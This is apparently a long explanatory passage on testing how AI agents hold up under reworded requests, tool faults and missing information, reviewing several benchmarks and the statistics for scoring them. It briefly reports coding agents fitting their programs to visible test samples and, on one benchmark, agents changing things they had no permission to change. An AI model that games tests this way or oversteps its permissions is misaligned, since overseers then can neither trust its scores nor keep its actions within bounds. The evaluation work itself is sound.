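The number ε is a sum of weights that Gupta assigned to the kinds of change, so it isn't a measured severity like the thickness of fog.

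The level of tool faults, λ, is either 0 or 0.2. At 0.2, each tool call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, so an episode with five calls has a 62% chance of at least one (1 − 0.825⁵ ≈ 0.62). A quarter of the faults are timeouts, and another quarter are rate limits, where a service rejects requests from a caller that has sent too many. The rest are truncated responses, changed data formats and out-of-date data.

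Gupta combines these into a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), which gives the chance, averaged over tasks, that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task when the rewording level is ε and the fault level is λ. The study used k = 2, so it measured the surface at six points.

Two agent designs attempted every task twice at each point: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. This produced 480 episodes for each of two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Another 320 episodes compared types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280.

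Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of episodes with the original wording and 88.1% at the highest level of rewording. Each figure comes from 160 episodes, half of them with tool faults, so the fall of 8.75 points is the difference between 155 successes and 141. If all the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be

0.0875 ± 1.96 × √(0.969 × 0.031/160 + 0.881 × 0.119/160) ≈ 0.0875 ± 0.057

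or about 3 to 14 points. The episodes aren't independent, because each group of 160 consists of the same 20 tasks run eight times. If all eight runs of a task always ended the same way, there would be only 20 independent results in each group, and the same formula would give an interval from −7 to 25 points. The real uncertainty is probably somewhere between these extremes. Comparing the two levels task by task could reduce it, but the published totals don't allow that. GPT-4o also did worse with reworded requests, falling from 95.0% to 88.8%, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation.

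The finding about faults is weaker. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, because agents succeeded 93.75% of the time when rate limits were the only fault and 96.25% with a mixture of faults. That is a difference of two episodes out of 80 (75 against 77 successes), too few to support a ranking. Gupta also attributes the same pair of losses, 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion, to tool faults in one place and to rewording in another. This could be a coincidence but is more likely a mistake.

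Gupta acknowledges that the tasks are synthetic, that two attempts per task are few, and that the heaviest planned level of rewording has not been tested. The paper also describes no separate check that each reworded request kept its meaning, so some of the 14 extra failures may be due to faults in the test. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The design is still useful because a tester can run the same grid on any model.

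### Scoring a test by hand

Suppose the shop runs 50 requests through its agent, each once normally and once with payment timeouts. The results are as follows.

| | Passes with timeouts | Fails with timeouts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes normally | 33 | 12 | 45 |
| Fails normally | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

Let N be the normal score, 45/50 = 0.90, and P the perturbed score, 36/50 = 0.72. Three common measures are

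Drop = N − P = 0.18, or 18 points

Ratio = P/N = 0.80

Relative degradation = (N − P)/N = 0.20, or 20%

The shop's requirement uses a different measure, the share of normally correct requests that the agent still gets right with timeouts. That share is 33/45, or 73%, well below the required 95%. It is lower than the ratio because the ratio also counts the three requests that passed only with timeouts.

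To see whether chance could explain the drop, the shop can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 15 requests whose result changed. If timeouts made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is

p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455)/2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways to get zero, one, two and three heads in 15 tosses, and multiplying by 2 includes equally uneven splits in the other direction. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 28. The size of the drop is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 4 to 32 points.

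The three requests that improved affect the p-value. If nine requests had got worse and none had improved, the drop would still be 18 points, but p would be 0.004. A tester who keeps only the two overall scores can't tell these cases apart.

This exact version of the test gives fewer false alarms than its threshold allows, so it also misses more real differences than necessary. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. At a 5% threshold, the rate averaged only 2%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here that gives 0.035 − 455/2¹⁵ ≈ 0.021.

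### How a ratio can flatter a weak agent

Relative degradation can favour weak agents, so a requirement that uses it also needs a minimum score. On one set of tasks in the *AgentPerturb* benchmark (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026), perturbation lowered Kimi-K3's score from 40.0 to 39.0 and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 85.5 to 80.6. Kimi-K3 lost a smaller share of its score (2.5%, compared with 5.7%), but GPT-5.6-Sol still scored more than twice as high under perturbation.

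One possible reason is that the weak agent solves only the easiest tasks, while the stronger agent also solves hard ones, where a small disturbance is more likely to cause failure. Comparing the two agents only on tasks that both normally solve would show whether this explains the difference.

Using the drop in points instead doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that normally scores 10% can't lose more than 10 points. Reporting N and P alongside any ratio lets readers see both the loss and the performance that remains.

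The same problem affects measures of where an agent breaks down. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level of perturbation at which its accuracy is below 80% of its normal accuracy. The shop's agent, at exactly 80%, would just avoid collapse. An agent that normally scores 30% could also drop to 24% without collapsing, though both scores are too low for a shop to use it.

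### Separating the perturbation from chance

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, even when nothing has changed. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, one model attempted the same task three times and scored between 0.000 and 0.679, although the software started in the same state each time.

Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between a configuration's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which is supposed to stop a model from choosing its words at random. If a tester runs the original and perturbed versions once each, a 3-point drop could therefore occur even if the perturbation had no effect.

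Jarmak reports that one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054, mostly because of a lead of 0.300 on a single task. After three more runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035, and the lead on that task was zero.

The shop can measure ordinary variation by running the normal version twice. If the two normal runs disagree on 8 of the 50 requests, roughly half of the 15 changes in the timeout test may be unrelated to timeouts. McNemar's test allows for this variation when it compares the totals, but it can't identify which of the 12 failures the timeouts caused. It also can't allow for changes that affect a whole batch, such as the provider updating the model between the normal runs and the perturbed ones. Alternating normal and perturbed runs reduces this problem.

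Variation can also bias the results if the run used to select tasks in the first step of the procedure also serves as the baseline. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 50 tasks. The tester runs them once, keeps the 40 that pass, and applies a perturbation that has no effect. About 32 of the 40 will pass the second time. Compared with the perfect score on the first run, the harmless change seems to have caused a 20% loss. The tester can avoid this error by selecting tasks using earlier runs, then comparing the perturbed run with a new normal run.

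### When the test itself is at fault

An unsolvable variant, such as one where the payment tool never recovers, makes a good agent look fragile. The tester should either discard it or count stopping and telling the customer as the correct result. Golsefid took the second approach with school mathematics problems, removing a necessary fact or adding an impossible premise, and gave credit for recognising that the problem had no answer.

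Testers often use a strong model to check that variants are solvable. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes giving Gemini 2.5 Flash original and paraphrased mathematics problems. Its answers to the two versions often agreed more than 95% of the time. A correct answer is good evidence that a variant is solvable, but the model may also fail a solvable variant because it is hard. If testers discard every variant the model fails, the remaining ones will be easier than the real range of conditions.

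Simulated faults can be easier to handle than real ones. ReliabilityBench decides separately whether each tool call fails, so the chance that three calls in a row fail is only about 0.5%, and retrying nearly always works. In a real outage, if one call fails, the next probably will too. The benchmark's timeouts also return an error without running the tool, so retrying is always safe. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of episodes where timeouts were the only fault, but this is no evidence that they would avoid paying a refund twice if the first call had gone through. The shop should take the length and pattern of its simulated outages from its own logs.

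When a model writes the perturbations, it may produce fluent paraphrases that look nothing like a hurried customer's message, or change the text less than the tester asked. To correct for edits that are too mild, Golsefid labels each variant by the change that the software measures in the text, so a variant requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2. However, the software measures how many characters changed, not how hard the task became. A model may also do better on text it wrote itself than on another model's text. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose the perturbations and also tested it, which could have given it an advantage. Using a different model to write the variants and including some real customer messages would help show whether this matters.

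Once perturbations are public, developers can tune their agents to them. The instruction "if a payment times out, retry up to three times" would help an agent pass a test with one to three harmless timeouts, but it would cause double refunds when the first payment had gone through. The coding agents in *AgentSWE* similarly fitted their programs to two visible samples. Training an agent to handle known faults is worthwhile, but testing it on those faults then can't show how it handles unfamiliar ones.

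Keeping a few reworded messages secret only partly helps, because an agent tuned to one sort of rewording will probably handle other messages reworded the same way. It is better to keep whole types of change out of development, just as the stricter runway tests held back whole airports. For example, the shop could let its developers test the agent against timeouts and paraphrases, and keep renamed fields and outdated policy documents for the final test. Each time the developers use the final results to fix the agent, the shop needs new types of change for the next test.

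## How current agents perform under altered conditions

Agents built on recent models usually cope when a tool fails briefly or returns its data in a new format. In tests at Princeton University, these agents lost about 3% of their accuracy on average because of tool faults. In another study, agents lost more than 20% of their normal score when faced with missing, irrelevant and incorrect information. More capable models seem to lose somewhat less, but the link is too weak for a developer to rely on.

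### Tool faults, new formats and rewording

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. They also worked on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the audit of its answer key.

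Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then tested three kinds of change separately. They injected faults into the tools, such as timeouts and authentication errors, with a probability of 20%. They changed the format of the tools' data, for instance by renaming fields or writing dates differently. Finally, they had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways.

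The score for each change is the agent's accuracy under that change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The table summarises the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* in late November 2026, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Change | Lowest of 15 agents | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| New data formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Reworded request | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

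Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed, but only two did when requests were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a failed tool seems a more serious problem than a change of phrase. One likely reason is that a failed call usually returns an error, which can prompt the agent to try again, while misreading a request produces no error. Some of the loss could also come from rewordings that changed a task's meaning, a common problem when a model writes the variants.

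The near-perfect scores for faults and formats apply only to the changes in this test, which the researchers describe as a subset of what agents meet in practice. An agent can also score high on robustness while completing few tasks. The tracker's page *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a robustness score of 0.98 for an agent that normally completes 20.5% of its tasks.

There are only 26 airline tasks, so small differences between agents on them mean little. In *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, normal accuracy is 60.3% and the score for rewording is 0.872. Rewording therefore lowers accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, the equivalent of two tasks.

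The researchers fixed four problems with their GAIA tests before publishing the results. Agents could open a file containing the correct answer, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and look up the answers on websites that host copies of GAIA. An agent that looks up an answer gets it right however the tester words the question, so these leaks could make an agent look more robust than it is. The fourth problem was a missing software component, which made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet.

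### Consistency and confidence

The five normal runs also measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if every run succeeds or every run fails, and the score falls towards 0 as the runs approach an even split. Four successes and one failure give 0.36. The 15 agents average 0.73 on the tracker, which is the score an agent would get if, for example, 58% of its tasks had the same outcome in all five runs and the rest split four to one.

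The first preprint made agents look less consistent than they were because its formula gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree. The researchers corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake. They still concluded that agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it consistently.

Agents chose a similar mix of actions on each attempt but took them in a different order. On the tracker, they average 0.84 for using the same kinds of action and 0.70 for using the same sequence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

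These figures may overstate the agents' consistency, because the researchers limited randomness by setting the temperature to zero where a model allowed it. A developer who uses a higher temperature to get better answers may see more variation.

The researchers also asked each agent, after it finished, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Calibration compares stated confidence with results, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

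Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 80.0% of tasks, but its discrimination score is 0.54, which means its confidence is almost as high when it fails as when it succeeds. An online shop could not use that confidence to decide which refunds staff should check.

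### Missing, irrelevant and incorrect information

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu and colleagues altered one of four kinds of information an agent works from: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of a tool. They removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or put in something incorrect, which makes twelve combinations. For the refund agent, a missing order number would be a gap in the request, and an old returns policy left beside the current one would be an irrelevant addition to the procedure.

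A language model chose and wrote the changes. A second model checked that each change altered only its target, kept the task's goal, and left some way to succeed. When a change removed something from the task, the agent could ask a simulated user for it.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers long jobs in ordinary software and scores them pass or fail. Ten models each attempted 25 tasks per benchmark, once normally and once with each of the twelve changes, for a total of 300 altered episodes per model on each benchmark. The index in the table is a general measure of capability published by the company Artificial Analysis.

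| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents: normal → altered | Share lost | Toolathlon: normal → altered | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
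| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model scored lower under altered conditions on both benchmarks, which is very unlikely to be chance. On APEX-Agents, a model's normal score was a poor predictor of how much it would lose. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest normal score there, 88.0, but ranked seventh of ten under altered conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's normal score was four points lower than Flash's, but it scored 33 points higher than Flash under altered conditions. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both had normal scores of 64.0, but Qwen lost almost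 three times as much.

The percentages for single models are much less certain than the averages, particularly on Toolathlon. Hunyuan's normal score of 16% there means it passed four of the 25 tasks, with one attempt at each. Its loss was 48%, but would have been 31% if it had passed three tasks and 59% if it had passed five. GPT-5.6-Sol's normal score of 34.0% is odd, because one pass-or-fail attempt at each of 25 tasks can only give a multiple of 4%.

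The choice of tasks could also affect the results. The study used 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks, those for which the normal run and all twelve altered runs finished within the computing budget. This may have favoured tasks that finish quickly.

Among the five models with separate scores for all twelve changes, the most harmful change differed by benchmark. On APEX-Agents, these models lost most when the procedure changed, and irrelevant information was the most damaging type of change. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change.

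Xu and colleagues conclude that where a change occurs matters more than its type, but their evidence for this is thin. When they compared how pairs of changes affected the same tasks, the average correlation was 0.45 for pairs with the same target, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs with nothing in common. For pairs of the same type, it was 0.37.

### How the agents failed

Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 episodes in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the normal version. In 27, the agent never mentioned a possible problem, and in two it expressed a passing doubt. In the remaining episode, it identified a problem, decided it couldn't finish, and stopped without asking the user. It never suspected that an instruction, a document or a tool's output had changed. The most common first error, in 13 episodes, was accepting a wrong value and carrying it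 through to the answer.

One APEX-Agents task shows how a single gap can cause a confident wrong answer. The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add for the buyer. The correct method takes the difference between the valuation multiples of the buyer and the acquisition, then multiplies it by the target company's earnings in millions of dollars:

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

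The researchers deleted the buyer's multiple, 17.1, from notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, then reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097, which is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds. The user's instruction to hold the buyer's multiple constant was a clue that the agent needed that number, but the agent dismissed the instruction as irrelevant.

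The 30 audited episodes are not a fair sample of failures in general. They all come from one model, which attempted each version only once, so some of the failures might have happened without any change. Ten of the 30 come from APEX-Agents. If all 300 altered episodes counted towards the APEX-Agents score, those ten account for only about 3 of the 41 points the model lost, and most of the loss came from episodes that were not audited.

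Agents can also use more tokens (the units of text a model processes) to succeed when conditions change. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on an average successful episode under altered conditions, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. Token use in a typical successful episode hardly changed. The average rose because a few episodes became very long, as the agent repeated itself or guessed at how a tool worked. A developer who sets a budget from the typical episode would miss this increase.

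Rewriting a tool's description lowered Hunyuan's success rate by 21 percentage points over 19 episodes, compared with about 5 points for removing a tool or adding a fictitious one. But this comparison rests on a net loss of four tasks against one. In one case, the new description of a file reader wrongly said it could open only certain kinds of file. Xu and colleagues point out that a tool with a false description still runs and gives no error, so the agent has no sign that it has misunderstood.

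### Noise tuned to cause failures

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, with four attempts at each task. Its types of noise come from logs of real conversations between users and agents. User noise includes vague, contradictory and irrelevant instructions. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete results and false or misleading content.

A language model generated the noise for each task. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions to lower a strong reference agent's score as far as they could while keeping the tasks solvable. The results are therefore closer to a bad case than to ordinary use, even though the noise categories come from ordinary use.

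The models lost 20.8% of their accuracy on average, and tool noise reduced accuracy more than user noise did. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.56 under user noise and to 0.42 under tool noise. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72 under user noise and to 0.61 under tool noise. According to the researchers, this is because an agent can often guess what a badly worded request means but can't guess what a failed database search would have returned.

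Contradictory instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise, and vague instructions did little harm. Failed calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise. For most models, noise in the middle of an episode did more harm than noise at the start or end. The figures for single kinds of noise warrant some caution because the paper gives two different scores for GPT-5.2 on delivery tasks under normal conditions, 51.0% in one table and 62.1% in another.

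### Agents that operate a computer screen

Some agents work from screenshots, and click and type as a person would. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies nine disruptions to each of 369 desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld, making 3,321 altered tasks. Five disruptions change what the agent sees, such as pop-up windows or a new screen resolution. Two are actions the agent did not take: an accidental click and a minimised window. The last two, a lost network connection and a login prompt, are present from the start.

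The best existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of tasks under normal conditions and an average of 18.7% with a disruption. Stray marks on the screen barely affected it (23.3%), but pop-ups cut its success rate to 10.3% and login prompts to 10.5%. It clicked on pop-ups even when they didn't cover the button it needed. After an accidental click opened a menu, it mistook the menu for the result of its own last action and started using it. With no network, it kept trying to use websites.

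The login figure may be partly unfair, since the agent was sometimes asked for a password it did not have. The scores are also weak evidence about current agents, because the models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o completed only 5.4% of the tasks even on an undisturbed screen.

Sun and colleagues also built a more robust version of UI-TARS by training it on disrupted screens and adding a second model to check for unexpected changes. It scored 22.9% with disruptions, 4.2 points more than the original. But its score without disruptions also rose by 3.6 points, so most of the gain was general improvement. The training tasks came from the same benchmark, which makes it hard to know how the agent would handle disruptions it had not been trained on.

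### Why the results differ

The Princeton team found that agents lose about 3% of their accuracy to tool faults and 5% to new formats, while Xu and colleagues found losses of 22% and 26%. An obvious explanation is that the Princeton changes mostly preserve the information an agent needs. After a temporary fault, the agent can get the data by calling the tool again, and a date in a new format is still the same date. By contrast, two of the three types of change in *AgentPerturb* remove information or replace it with something incorrect.

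This explanation fits the Toolathlon results well, because missing information in the user's request did by far the most harm there. It fits the APEX-Agents results poorly, because the most harmful change there was adding irrelevant information, which leaves every true fact in place. The rules for writing the changes also required that a careful agent could still reach the original answer. Many of the "incorrect" changes were misspelled names or wrong capital letters, and much of the "missing" information was still available in another document or from the user, but the agents often failed to look for it.

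The two studies differ in other ways that could account for some of the gap. They have no models in common and used different tasks and scaffolds. Xu and colleagues ran each version of a task once, and on APEX-Agents they deducted marks for partly correct work. Even in the Princeton study, agents lost 14% of their accuracy to rewording that preserved the meaning, which is closer to the *AgentPerturb* losses than to the 3% loss from tool faults. Running both sets of changes on the same models and tasks would show how much the loss of information matters.

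Tool faults can do more harm than the Princeton figures suggest. Failed calls were among the most damaging changes in *AgentNoiseBench*. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) injected six classes of tool failure into tasks in which agents look up and update patients' records. On tasks that an agent had solved without faults, nine model configurations failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of the runs with faults.

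The researchers then added software between the agent and its tools to check the data the agent reads and work out whether uncertain updates took effect. This raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 points. The size of the improvement suggests that many failures came from bad data or uncertain updates. Retrying does not reliably fix either problem, and retrying an update can cause the kind of double payment that the shop's timeout requirement guards against.

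### Whether more capable models are more robust

Some developers may hope that this problem will disappear as models improve. A more capable model should be better at understanding a badly worded request, noticing a missing figure and finding another way to get it.

Several results suggest that more capable models are more robust. In *AgentPerturb*, the three most capable models lost, on average, less than half as much performance as the other seven. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness generally improves with model size. GPT-5.5 also improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.2. On the 26 airline tasks, accuracy rose from 60.3% for GPT-5.2 to 79.5% in *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the score for robustness to rewording rose from 0.872 to 1.000.

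The Toolathlon scores are perhaps the best evidence that normal scores predict performance under altered conditions. The ten models rank in almost the same order by normal score as by altered score, with a correlation of about 0.98, and the same model comes first in both rankings. On APEX-Agents, however, the model with the best normal score, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lost the largest share of its score under altered conditions.

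Xu and colleagues tested whether more capable models are more robust by comparing each model's capability index with the share of its score that it lost. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. Their published figures give rank correlations of about 0.30 for APEX-Agents and 0.36 for Toolathlon, where 1 would mean that a more capable model always lost less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, but one lost 4.4% of its score on APEX-Agents and the other lost 46.6%. GLM-5.2 is more capable than GLM-5.1 but lost more than twice as much on Toolathlon.

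This doesn't show that capability makes no difference. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, and reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.35 would take about 60 models. Single runs on 25 tasks add noise, which makes any real link look weaker. The index is also approximate, because Xu and colleagues used the best published score for each model's family, which was not always the score of the exact version they tested.

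The Princeton tracker shows a similar pattern, with a rank correlation of only about 0.16 between accuracy and robustness to rewording across its 15 agents. Leaving out the three agents with accuracy below 30% raises the correlation to about 0.4, probably because robustness is measured as a ratio, which overstates the robustness of agents with little accuracy to lose. With twelve agents, a correlation of 0.4 is still not statistically significant.

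Reasoning ability may not help much either. Wang and colleagues report in *AgentNoiseBench* that models that reason at length before acting were generally less robust than those that don't, because they built elaborate arguments to explain the noise. But their table is less clear. Five of the seven models they tested both with and without reasoning lost a smaller share of their score with it on, under tool noise on τ²-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without it. Rabanser and colleagues also found reasoning models generally more reliable, though these models' reliability had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

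Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They agree that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may always fail on the same tasks, which a developer can work around, while the other fails unpredictably. They add that an agent can be very accurate on a benchmark and still do much worse when its inputs change slightly.

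They also expect agents to stay well below perfect accuracy because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This part of the reply is less convincing for a company that uses an agent for one fixed job. Refund requests don't get harder as models improve, so a refund agent could approach perfect accuracy on ordinary requests long before agents master the newest benchmark. The company would still have to test whether that accuracy holds under altered conditions.

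Published comparisons of agents under normal and altered conditions do not yet cover the newest models. The most recent models on the Princeton tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark *Incident-Arena* (October 2026) includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it tests agents on repairing faults that the testers planted in a system. Its scores therefore measure repair skill, not how much an agent's performance drops when something goes wrong during other work.

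For five of the recent models tested on the benchmark, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, between a quarter and a third of failures involved changing something the agent had no permission to change, compared with about a tenth for three of OpenAI's models. The models ran in different scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference.

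## Repeated runs and rare failures

Testers can run each task several times to see how often an agent fails at something it can do. That works for common failures, but a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs is unlikely to appear in a test of ordinary size. To estimate how often it occurs, a tester has to look for it under the conditions that cause it, then correct for how rare those conditions are.

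### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Besides pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, testers use pass@k, the probability that it succeeds on at least one. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Benchmarks report the average of each measure over all their tasks.

Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced pass^k, gives these estimates for a single task:

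pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the estimate of pass^k is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose the shop's agent handles a request correctly in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 28 contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Only one pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%.

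A simpler estimate of pass^k is (c/n)ᵏ, which gives 64% here. It is slightly too high on average, because when c/n overestimates the true success rate, it raises the result more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, sets out both estimates.

The unbiased estimate is very noisy for a single task when k is close to n. With ten runs and k = 8, it can take only four values: 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, 2.2% for eight, and 0% for fewer. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time, but *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates 2.2% from eight successes in ten runs and treats it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran each of 507 tasks 20 times, and *APEX-Agents* (2026)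 ran each of 480 tasks eight times.

### Two agents with 90% accuracy

Suppose agent A always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the others, while agent B solves each task in 90% of runs.

| | Accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agent B | 0.90 | above 0.9999 | 0.43 |

B's pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. A customer who asks for one refund has the same chance of success with either agent. The difference matters to someone who repeats a task, such as an accountant who has the agent prepare the same report every week. With agent A, 90% of accountants get eight correct reports in eight weeks and the other 10% get none. With agent B, nearly every accountant gets some correct reports, but only 43% get all eight.

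These figures don't apply to eight different customers in a row. If their requests are a random mix, each has a 90% chance of success with either agent, so the chance that all eight succeed is 43% for both.

Agent B is the better choice if the user can check each result and safely try again. *τ-bench* therefore recommends pass@k for work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out a correct attempt, and pass^k for customer service, where trying again can't undo a mistake such as a refund to the wrong card. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, uses pass^k because operators can't keep retrying until something works.

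Real agents fall between A and B, as the Princeton consistency scores showed. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, a large gap between pass@k and pass^k suggests that success depends heavily on chance.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when an agent passes every run, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the agent may still fail sometimes.

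A tester can still find an upper limit. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough clean runs to make this chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit p of 5%, the result is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 clean runs. For small p, the number of runs needed is close to 3/p.

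| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

An agent needs a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 1%, it completes 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. Allowing one failure makes the test easier to pass, but the tester then needs 93 runs to support the same claim.

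Repeating the test until the agent passes undermines the result. An agent with a 5% failure rate has a 4.8% chance of passing all 59 runs of a test. If its developers make ten changes that have no effect and run a new 59-run test after each, the agent has a 39% chance of passing at least one of them.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tested a small language model on writing code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. The original model and a version with extra security training both typically produced no failures in 2,000 attempts. That puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on each model's failure rate, but it doesn't show whether the extra training helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it did.

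Whether 0.15% is low enough depends on how many requests the agent handles. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of requests to get the expected number of incidents. An agent could therefore pass 2,000 test runs without a failure and still fail 1,500 times over a million requests. The expected number also depends on what the tester counts as a failure, so the study repeats its calculation under several definitions.

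### When runs are not independent

This calculation, like the margin of error for a test score, assumes independent runs on the same mix of requests the agent will handle. Repeating one request many times does not meet this condition. Raj and colleagues assume only that runs are independent for a fixed prompt, which supports a claim only about that prompt.

The error can be large. Agent A fails on 10% of requests, but if a tester picks one request at random and runs it 59 times, there is a 90% chance that A solves it every time. If the tester instead picks 59 requests at random and runs each once, the chance that all succeed is only 0.2%.

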